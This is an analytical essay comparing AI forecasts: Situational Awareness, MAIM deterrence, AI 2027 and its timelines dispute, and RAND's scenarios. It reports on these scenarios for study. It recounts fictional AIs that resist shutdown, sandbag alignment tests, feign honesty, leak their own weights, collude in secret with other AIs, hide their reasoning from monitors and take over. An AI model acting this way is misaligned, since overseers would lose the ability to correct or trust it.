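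Aschenbrenner thinks the leader in AI could even disarm a nuclear power. Better sensors would find its submarines, tiny drones would sabotage its launchers, and cheap interceptors would stop the remaining missiles. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead this large a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defines as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter Considerations on AI Arms Races*).

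Aschenbrenner warned against writing China off. Its factories could already make chips of about the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and in ten years it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It lacked the best algorithms, but he thought it could steal them. In *Lock Down the Labs* he estimated that American laboratories' secrets could be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger, and predicted that crucial ones would reach China within 12 to 24 months. Thousands of people had access to them, with almost no background checks. Google DeepMind, perhaps the best-protected laboratory, admitted to being at level 0 on a security scale of 0 to 4.

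Aschenbrenner worried most about a rival stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. A country that had been far behind could then start an intelligence explosion of its own, and neither side would have time for safety. He therefore treated winning the race as a condition of safety. The United States could pause for six months to check that its systems were under control if it had a two-year lead, but not if it had a two-month lead.

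Aschenbrenner dismisses a treaty in the early stages because, if a few months' lead could decide everything, each side would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to do so. Once the United States is clearly winning, he wants it to offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits.

### The Manhattan Project as evidence

*The Project* describes how Washington would come to launch a government AI project. Around 2026 or 2027, officials become frightened, perhaps because an AI system helps a novice make a biological weapon or because investigators find Chinese spies in the AI laboratories. The companies merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress pays trillions for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner expects the government's relationship with the companies to be more like the Pentagon's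 with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the government would not need to own them.

Aschenbrenner draws on two episodes to predict a government AI project. The physicist Leo Szilard saw early that an atomic bomb was possible and drafted the letter that Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Officials responded slowly. Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941. In early 2020, American leaders played down Covid for weeks before the country shut down and Congress appropriated more than 10 percent of national income.

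Both episodes show that a slow government can suddenly do a great deal, but Aschenbrenner chose only cases in which it did. A fairer sample would include threats that governments saw coming and did little about, such as climate change, which he himself cites as an example of failed treaties. Unlike the AI companies, work on the atomic bomb also had no customers or shareholders before the government took it on. He answers this partly by pointing to Boeing, which built bombers for the state and later used the technology in its passenger jets.

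### One author, one path

In *Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner describes the series as "the single most likely scenario" for the rest of the decade, and says he has almost certainly got important parts wrong. He gives no probabilities for the five links in his forecast, but if each had an 80 percent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a 33 percent chance. So a scenario can be more likely than any other and still probably not happen. Shell's planners wrote contrasting scenarios partly for this reason, while Aschenbrenner follows one main path and mentions the others in passing.

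Aschenbrenner wants to persuade as well as forecast. He calls his position "AGI realism" and insists that America must lead. He describes his main claim about the government project as "descriptive", but he also argues that an early start would be better and that leaving superintelligence to start-ups would be reckless. A reader can accept either the forecast or the recommendation without the other. Some of his sources are hard to check because he lists "SF-gossip", meaning talk in San Francisco's AI circles, alongside public information and his own ideas.

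Aschenbrenner's career affects how people read him. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he was fired for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) mentions the fund in its summary, and an undated Aalborg University course page puts the fund's size at more than $1.5 billion.

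As an investor in AI, Aschenbrenner gains when others come to share his expectations, which is a reason to check his numbers. His heavy bet on Nvidia in early 2023, made with his own money before he published Situational Awareness, suggests he meant what he wrote. Profits from such bets would support his forecasts about computing power and demand, but they would be little evidence of whether superintelligence can disarm a nuclear state or whether Congress will pay for a national project.

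### Whether a lead could defeat nuclear weapons

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon disputes the military part of the argument. He argues that AGI would provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence against a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker cannot rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. The Gulf War does not test this argument because Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991.

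A disarming strike would need a very high success rate against each warhead. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently. On average two survive, and the chance of destroying all 200 is about 13 percent. Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would push the odds per warhead much higher, or find a way to disable all of them together. Nobody can rule that out, but he infers it from the expected speed of invention and doesn't explain in detail how an attacker would know in advance that the method would work.

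War could still break out even if Fearon's argument is correct. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that wrongly expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack first. Miles Brundage adds that competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security, which undercuts Aschenbrenner's hope that winning a race will leave time for caution. Sarah Kreps, by contrast, sees the greatest danger in a long period when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer.

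### Can a forecast start a race?

*Situational Awareness* may also help cause the race it describes. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes this objection at length and calls his narrative "performative". It draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that governments in the twentieth century failed to remove threats to human survival because they treated them as matters of national defence, to be met with military force and deterrence, instead of as dangers to all humanity. If American officials come to see AI as a weapon that China must not get first, Chinese officials have reason to see it the same way.

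Whether a forecast of a race can help start one depends on what each side stands to gain. Suppose two states can each race or hold back, and one of them has these invented payoffs: 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. If it thinks its rival will race with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 4 × (1 − *p*) from holding back and 3 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p* from racing, so holding back is better as long as *p* is below one third. An essay that raised Beijing's estimate of *p* from 20 to 50 percent could therefore start a race that neither side wanted.

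If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better whatever the rival does, and a forecast does not change the best choice. Aschenbrenner believes the winner gains complete dominance, which is close to this second case, so he expects the race to happen whether anyone likes it or not. His critics' fear makes most sense in the first case. But the values also depend on what governments believe, so an author who convinces them that the winner takes everything may move them from the first case to the second.

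In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that the Chinese Communist Party had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI, and he wrote that he did not know its intentions. He expected it to join the race after seeing American progress and spending. A huge, openly military American project would be the clearest possible signal of AGI's importance. He supports his fears with the Party's record of repression at home, which is good evidence of how it might use superintelligence but weaker evidence that it would risk a race to build it.

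*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of a government AGI project into the mainstream, and notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. It also reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years, so the commission might have proposed it without him.

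### Deterrence by sabotage

Aschenbrenner mentions in a footnote that states falling behind would have a strong incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a rival account on this incentive in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a Manhattan-style project to monopolise superintelligence would provoke other states to attack it and stop it.

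Hendrycks and colleagues describe an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If the United States started a project like the one Aschenbrenner forecasts, China would have reason to disable it. Success would let the United States dominate China, and failure would leave a system that nobody controls, which would threaten everyone. The United States can foresee China's response, so it does not start, and China holds back for the same reason. States could begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues say they do not advocate the attacks they describe. As with Aschenbrenner's project, officials may still read the description as a plan.

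*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that such a standoff may arise by default, but says it would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and sabotage it. The paper cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and the later cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. These cases show that states will sabotage a weapon they fear, but none involved two equally strong powers restraining each other, and North Korea still built a bomb.

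Sabotage may also achieve too little. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post in which Hendrycks presented the idea, objected that cyberattacks disable a data centre for days or weeks at most, and that there are dozens of large sites. If each attack closed a site for two weeks, an attacker would need 26 successful attacks a year to keep just one site closed. AI could make attacks more powerful, but it would also help the defenders.

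*Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that deterrence has one advantage over a race, which is that both sides slow down. But if defences improve until projects are too secure for covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes remains, which the authors consider dangerously unstable. This is a problem for anyone who wants to combine the two strategies, because the guards, sealed networks and secret sites that Aschenbrenner recommends against spies would also keep out saboteurs and hide the project's progress from rivals. Mueller also notes that a state cannot credibly threaten to punish sabotage if it may never learn who was responsible.

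In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the contest between the United States and China mathematically. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, even though both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two sides end up sabotaging each other. Powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds dangers both countries share, such as misuse or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals.

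## AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues

One of the shared dangers in Root's model, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, drives the plot of *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The scenario follows an AI race from summer 2025 onwards, month by month once it reaches 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills humanity in 2030. In the other, a committee of ten to twenty American executives and officials keeps control of superintelligence.

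Daniel Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project and used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. An AI scenario he published in 2021 held up well. He wrote AI 2027 with the researchers Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts in a livelier style. US Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Aschenbrenner also expected AI to automate AI research around 2027, and he wanted a large American lead because it would leave time for safety. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe what might happen if the lead is small. In their story, the Americans have evidence that their best system is working against them but are afraid to switch it off because China is two months behind.

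### From coding assistant to Agent-4

The leading company in the scenario is OpenBrain, which is fictional to avoid singling out a real company. Its American rivals are three to nine months behind, and the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is about six months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, and AI 2027 tracks its success with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and the other half comes from more computing power, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress about fivefold.

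| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | What it can do | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well under close management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the top human experts at running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any human, faster and more cheaply | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Leaves most human researchers with nothing useful to add | 10 |
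| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any human | 50 |

The multiplier grows much more slowly than the workforce. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed, but algorithms improve only four times as fast because coding is only part of the work. In September it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed, equivalent to 15 million researchers at normal speed. Progress speeds up only 50-fold because they share a limited number of chips for experiments. AI 2027 still assumes a larger gain than Aschenbrenner, who expected a tenfold speedup from 100 million automated researchers, although each copy of Agent-4 is also better than any human researcher.

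Agent-4 develops the wrong goals during training. OpenBrain rewards its systems mostly for succeeding at difficult tasks. It also rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions it can't tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest, so Agent-3 learns to produce whatever looks good to its overseers. Agent-4 comes to care about AI research, its own influence and not being shut down, and it follows the company's rules only as far as it has to. It plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself.

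OpenBrain has also made its systems' reasoning hard to read. Older models reasoned by writing notes to themselves in English. From March 2027, OpenBrain's models instead pass themselves long lists of numbers, which Kokotajlo and colleagues call "neuralese". These carry over a thousand times more information, but humans can't read them. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that if the first systems to automate AI research still reasoned mostly in honest English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

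In September the safety team finds evidence, but not proof, that Agent-4 is misaligned. When researchers add random noise to copies of the model, its performance on some alignment tasks improves, as if it had been putting some of its ability into sabotaging them. Detectors that read its internal activity have picked up thoughts about deception and takeover, but they also give false alarms. The safety team wants to switch Agent-4 off and go back to Agent-3.

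### Chips, spies and a two-month lead

China's main handicap in the story is a shortage of chips. In mid-2026 it has about 12 percent of the world's computing power for AI, from smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the best. By August 2027 its share is 10 percent, while American companies have 70 percent, including 20 percent for OpenBrain.

China makes up for part of this by concentrating its resources. It nationalises AI research and builds a guarded zone for DeepCent's largest data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. By August 2027 DeepCent has almost all Chinese computing power for AI, while OpenBrain's American rivals keep their own. DeepCent therefore competes with 10 percent of the world's AI computing power against OpenBrain's 20 percent, although the United States as a whole has 70 percent. DeepCent improves its algorithms about half as fast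 as OpenBrain.

In mid-2026 China's intelligence services think they can steal OpenBrain's model weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They wait for a better model instead of taking Agent-1 immediately, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027. Using an insider's credentials, the thieves break into about 25 servers and copy about 4 percent of the model, or 100 gigabytes, from each. They transfer each piece at just under one gigabyte a second, which takes a couple of minutes and avoids a conspicuous spike in traffic. The whole theft takes less than two hours.

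An AI system monitoring OpenBrain's network detects China's theft of the company's model, and the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. They do little damage because China has already cut its guarded AI development zone off from outside networks. Critics found the same weakness in the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Both governments move forces around Taiwan.

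By August both sides are planning more drastic measures. American officials consider using the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry, to give OpenBrain other companies' data centres. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent. The officials also ask the Pentagon for a plan to bomb Chinese data centres. Chinese hawks want to act against Taiwan, which still makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips. China also proposes arms control, because it has the most to lose from a continued race, but American diplomats show no interest.

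When the safety team raises the alarm about Agent-4, OpenBrain's lead is two months, which Aschenbrenner considered too short for a six-month safety pause.

### Six votes to four

In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and OpenBrain executives, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story then splits into a version where the committee votes 6–4 to continue and humanity goes extinct, and one where two members switch sides, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and humanity survives.

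In the race ending, which the AI Futures Project presents as the more likely one, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins over the committee and then the government, mostly by giving excellent advice. China's leader, frightened by his own experts' warnings about misalignment, offers large concessions for a treaty. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that he shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

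In 2028 Agent-5 tells American generals that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AI tells Chinese generals the same about America. Both countries open special economic zones where AI directs the construction of factories and robots without the usual permits, and by the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to disarm and to replace both AI systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everyone. But the two misaligned systems have made a deal, and Consensus-1 serves only them. In mid-2030, once it no longer needs people, it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, triggers them with a chemical spray, and hunts down the survivors with drones.

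In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain first cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share their memories. The company brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies about their past work. The copies can't coordinate their answers, and their contradictions give the researchers enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot without its overseers noticing. It speeds up research only 20-fold, while Agent-4 had reached 70-fold, so OpenBrain loses its lead.

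The President uses the Defense Production Act to regain the lead, giving OpenBrain most of its rivals' computing power and leaving it with five times as much as DeepCent. OpenBrain uses this lead to develop better-aligned successors, and in April 2028 it has Safer-4, a superintelligence. China considers going to war to stop the Americans from pulling away. It also chooses an alignment method that is meant to make its AI safe without slowing development. The method fails, and DeepCent's new model hides its real goals from its owners.

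This version also ends with a treaty between the AIs. DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it does not care about China, and offers to betray it in exchange for a share of outer space. The two systems write a peace treaty for the public and a secret agreement for themselves. Consensus-1 will enforce both, running on new chips that can run nothing else. Once most chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to break the treaty would first have to defeat its own infrastructure, so neither side has to find every old chip. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. Around 2030, a bloodless coup removes the Chinese Communist Party from power.

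The second ending depends on a lot of luck. The systems being tested write most of the tests of Safer-4, and some researchers beg for more time but don't get it. The committee that controls Safer-4 could also keep its power forever, and the scenario leaves open whether it does. Kokotajlo and colleagues recommend neither ending. In July 2026 they published their own proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that in this plan the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

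### How they wrote it

The team wrote the period from the time of writing to mid-2025, then kept asking what would happen next until it reached an ending. It then discarded the draft and started again. Lifland had written a first version in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined a few months later. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the text, and more than 100 people commented on it, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical research. The AI Futures Project offered $100 to anyone who found an error and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario, according to its *About Us* page.

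The team wrote the race ending first. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that they added a second ending partly to show what success might look like and partly because a single ending would have made them seem more certain than they were. They tried for a while to write a better slowdown ending, in which the world would survive even if alignment took much longer than a few months, but gave up because they could not make the politics realistic. Lifland considers this a useful discovery about how hard a long pause would be. It could also reflect what this team found easy to imagine. The team later wrote a plan that includes such a pause, but as a recommendation rather than a forecast.

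Lifland also explained why the team did not just write down the most likely event for each month. If each month has a 3 percent chance of some upheaval, the most likely month is always a quiet one, yet the chance of at least one upheaval over two years is about 52 percent. A story made only of the most likely months would therefore probably be too calm. The team tried to include a realistic amount of surprise, and Lifland suspects that it included too little. He admits that many details are improbable. For example, he put the chance that AI systems would develop the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10 or 20 percent, but any other specific goals would also have been unlikely.

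Five research supplements accompany the scenario, and they shaped it to different degrees. Dean forecast computing power early on, and the team used his numbers directly in the story. He also wrote the forecast of how well companies would guard their models. The supplement on AI goals grew out of a list of hypotheses, and the team used the one it thought most likely. The forecasts of timelines (when AI would automate coding) and takeoff (how fast it would improve after that) came later, when moving the story to 2028 or changing its speed would have required a lot of rewriting. Lifland said that the takeoff forecast helped the team space out the milestones, but that otherwise the two forecasts mostly explained the team's reasoning.

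The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* divides the progress from automated coding to superintelligence into steps. For each step, the forecasters estimate how long humans would need without AI, then shorten that time according to how much AI speeds up research. If humans needed four years for a step and AI made research ten times as fast throughout, the step would take just under five months. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, an AI system that matches the best humans at all AI research in August, one far beyond them in November, and superintelligence in December. The team thought the sequence could plausibly run five times faster or slower. At the slow end, it would take almost four years instead of nine months, giving the committee much more time to decide.

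### From the length of a task to a date

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will have a superhuman coder. It defines this as a system that would let the company use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent working 30 times as fast as the company's best research engineer.

Their simpler method starts from measurements by METR, which times skilled people on software tasks and then gives AI systems the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. In early 2025 the best public model completed 15-minute tasks 80 percent of the time. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic used 4.5 months as their central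 estimate of the doubling time.

To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster must estimate how long a task AI has to handle before it can replace a company's engineers. Jurkovic's central estimate was a month and a half of work, or about 250 hours. Lifland's was ten years, or about 20,000 hours, mainly because he thought METR's tasks were tidier than real work.

A simplified calculation illustrates the method, using the forecasters' central values and leaving out the ranges around them and any help that AI gives to research. Going from 15 minutes to 250 hours is a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. At 4.5 months each, ten doublings take 45 months, from March 2025 to December 2028.

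Lifland and Jurkovic also considered it quite possible that growth would speed up, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. The first would then take 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and all ten together about 29 months, ending in August 2027. They added four months for making the system fast and cheap enough and subtracted about one because companies have better models internally than they have released, which moved the date to November 2027.

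| Illustrative date, before these adjustments | AI must handle 250-hour tasks | AI must handle 20,000-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| Each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last | August 2027 | April 2028 |

Lifland's higher requirement delays the superhuman coder by more than two years if growth is steady, but by only eight months if it accelerates. Lifland gave accelerating growth a 45 percent chance and Jurkovic gave it 40 percent, with most of the rest on steady growth. Their full model draws a random value for each input from a range, repeats the calculation many times, and counts how often each date comes up. It also includes AI speeding up the research along the way, which makes the dates earlier.

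The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which models can be compared with human experts. The forecasters estimate when AI will match the best humans on five of them, then add time for everything that makes real work harder, such as huge codebases and the lack of an automatic score. Lifland estimated that learning to work without such scores would take six months at the 2024 pace of progress, while professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated 18. A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that this kind of forecast has a poor record, because people discover new gaps whenever AI closes the old ones. The reply there accepted the warning but argued that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work.

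### The dispute over the timelines model

In June 2025 the pseudonymous forum writer titotal published a long critique of the timelines model, including its code. It mainly criticized the accelerating curve. If the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite by the end of 2028, even if the best models in 2025 could do only one-second tasks. The forecast is hard to describe as an extrapolation from the data, because it barely depends on how good AI is today. Titotal also argued that the model fitted past progress poorly and that a graph published with the scenario did not come from the model.

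Lifland has defended the shape of the curve. He told AXRP that an AI system will some day be better than the best human at practically every task, however long. Its time horizon will then be infinite by any sensible measure, and steady doublings can never reach infinity, so the doublings must speed up at some point. He also thinks that an AI system able to do a 100-year task would need few new skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one minute to five takes many. This is a good argument that growth will eventually accelerate, but it doesn't establish when. When the interviewer asked why the curve should reach infinity in 2027 and not in 2053, Lifland called this perhaps the method's biggest limitation. He had set the rate of acceleration mostly by his intuition about how much harder each longer task is, giving only a little weight to past data.

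The team accepted other criticisms. Lifland had already moved his model's central date from 2027 to 2029 in May, after earlier feedback. In July 2025 the AI Futures Project announced changes that pushed the median back by a year and a half, and in December it replaced the graph because the original curve had been generated incorrectly. Lifland and Jurkovic also reported a bug in the code that calculates how much AI speeds up research before it automates coding. In their example, research halfway to the superhuman coder should have run 1.87 times as fast as without AI, but the code calculated 3.06 times. The bug alone made the forecast about nine months too early.

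The same month, the team published a new model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team expected less help from AI before that point. The team changed some assumptions but kept the one titotal criticized most, that growth accelerates, which Lifland now considers 90 percent likely.

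The critique showed that the model's dates came more from judgement than from measurement, and Lifland and Jurkovic have since acknowledged much the same in a disclaimer. It does less damage to the scenario, because the scenario's year came from Kokotajlo's expectations and not from the model. In 2024 he thought that AI was already good at most things except long projects, and that a few more rounds of much larger training might fix that. The year could also be a good guess even though the calculation was flawed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 the team judged events to be moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario.

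### A most likely year that was not the median

Many readers took the title to mean that the team expected superhuman AI in 2027, and some complained when they learned that most of its members expected it later. 2027 was the team's mode, the single most likely year. The median is the year by which the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened, and it can be much later. A forecaster might give AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 18 percent in 2027, 14 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, with the remaining 48 percent spread thinly over later decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029, and she gives a 72 percent chance that 2027 will end without AGI.

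The gap was real in the published forecasts. These are the median years for a superhuman coder in April 2025, from Lifland and Jurkovic:

| Method | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in task length | 2027 | 2027 | No forecast |
| RE-Bench plus gaps | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Overall judgement | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The overall judgements allow for things outside the models, such as wars and recessions. Lifland's 80 percent range ran from 2026 to beyond 2050. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team started writing and was somewhat later by the time it published.

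In November 2025 the team added a note to the top of the scenario saying that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its medians were "somewhat longer". The team had disclosed this in the supplements in April, but far more people read the story, and the single year in the title and the chapters named after months make the forecast seem more definite than it was. The choice of year matters less to the story's politics. A race with a stolen model and a two-month lead would be just as dangerous in 2032, unless the extra years brought better security, a treaty or progress on alignment.

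### Would the rest of the world stand still?

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts that the plague in the scenario would wipe out humanity. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that the scenario gives the world extraordinary technology within a few years but lets only the attacker use it. If one AI system can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, others should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors that detect viruses, and a plague would then be far from certain to kill everyone. He accepts that many of these defences look unrealistic on a short timeline today, but replies that the scenario assumes far more advanced technology.

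By 2030 in the scenario, people have no AI of their own to build defences with, because the American and Chinese systems have merged into Consensus-1 and everyone relies on its advice. Lifland told AXRP that once misaligned systems run everything, the outcome is overdetermined, and that the biological weapon was just one way to make it concrete. Buterin's objection is therefore strongest before the merger. If several independent systems exist in 2028 and at least one is aligned, people could harden their defences in time. Better technology doesn't help if every advanced system is misaligned or if they all depend on one company's models. So Buterin and Kokotajlo's team disagree more about how many trustworthy AI systems there will be than about biology.

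Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the scenario's pace. In *AI as Normal Technology*, also published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them are separate stages, and the last depends on how fast organisations and laws change. Hospitals, banks and armies adopt new software slowly because mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which would leave time to correct mistakes.

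This argument applies more strongly to some parts of AI 2027 than to others. The intelligence explosion needs almost no adoption outside OpenBrain, which keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 to itself and uses them on its own research, so slow adoption in hospitals doesn't delay it. The time that experiments take could delay it, and the scenario allows for this by having 300,000 superhuman researchers speed up progress only 50-fold, a figure that rests on judgement. Slow adoption is a bigger problem for the events of 2028, when robots and factories multiply within months. The scenario relies on the arms race to explain this speed. Each government waives its rules in the special economic zones and hands weapons to AI because it fears that the other will do so first. The limits on adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are partly political decisions, which frightened governments can reverse.

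In a later joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two sides agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if it came soon. They still disagree about whether it will come soon.

### A variant in which Agent-4 fights back

In early 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a variant titled *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, written by a participant in a research training programme named in the text as Steven. It keeps the dates and changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind, and Agent-4 doesn't accept being shut down.

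When Agent-4 realises that OpenBrain may switch it off, it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and covers their tracks. In China it forms an alliance with DeepCent's model, which is also misaligned. The American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3, a rival company's model, test each other, and shuts Agent-4 down on inconclusive evidence. Agent-4 then publishes its weights online and offers its services to dozens of governments as protection against American dominance. More than a dozen accept, including Russia, Iran, India and Brazil. Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the United States doesn't stop.

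The AI systems then negotiate. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, so they settle for three quarters of outer space and leave the rest, along with Earth, to Elara-3 and the humans it serves. To enforce the truce until new chips are ready, the world shuts down about 90 percent of its AI computing power.

The extra companies help humanity in this version. They release powerful models earlier, and one causes four deaths in a hospital, so the public and the government are already alarmed when the news about Agent-4 breaks. One of the three companies also succeeds at alignment. But Steven, who is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, also made alignment slightly easier and made the American government somewhat more competent. The better outcome could come from those changes as much as from the competition.

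In his comments on the variant, Kokotajlo concedes a flaw in the original slowdown ending, where Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. He thinks Agent-4 would probably have found a way to resist, which makes the hopeful ending of AI 2027 harder to reach than the scenario suggests. He finds the variant's upheavals and sudden treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, but he takes them seriously because similar things happen quite often in the team's tabletop exercises. Those exercises start from the situation in AI 2027, with a superhuman coder in America and a stolen copy in China, so they can show what players do in that situation but not how likely it is to arise.

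## RAND's eight futures after AGI and other sets of scenarios

Exercises that start from AI 2027 can't prepare players for a future in which China leads, AGI turns out to be cheap, or governments stop it before it arrives. Several research institutes have written sets of contrasting futures to cover more possibilities. RAND published a set of eight in July 2025. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) cites Situational Awareness and AI 2027 as detailed scenarios and aims to show policymakers a broader range of outcomes.

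The eight futures have no dates or characters. Each has a description of less than a page, followed by a discussion of what would have to be true for it to happen.

### From four futures to eight

*AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) had already sketched four futures that differed in who controlled AI. In these, American companies stay in charge with little regulation, the US government takes over, three Chinese organisations surprise the world with a breakthrough, or an international consortium of governments and companies develops AI. The experts consulted for it thought China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance, though it might be better at putting existing AI to use. The paper also held that AI had no obvious inputs for governments to control, because data and computing power were widely available.

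Both judgements had changed by 2025. Almost all the experts interviewed for the new report ranked China second in AI, citing its many developers, large technology companies and state support. Pavel and colleagues now treated export controls on chips as one of Washington's main ways to influence how many countries and companies reach AGI. In 2023 they had kept the scenario of a Chinese breakthrough even though their experts doubted it, so readers had at least considered a stronger China before the experts' view changed.

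For the 2025 report, the team reviewed academic work on AI and geopolitics. They found little theory, so they added statements from industry, journalists and technologists. They then drafted scenarios and tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They grouped the drafts by whether humans succeed in governing AGI. In the two scenarios where humans succeed, AGI brings a new renaissance under strict controls, or governments halt it because it looks too dangerous. In the three where they fail, AI itself dominates, one country or alliance monopolises it, or armed groups use it to weaken states until the world resembles the Middle Ages.

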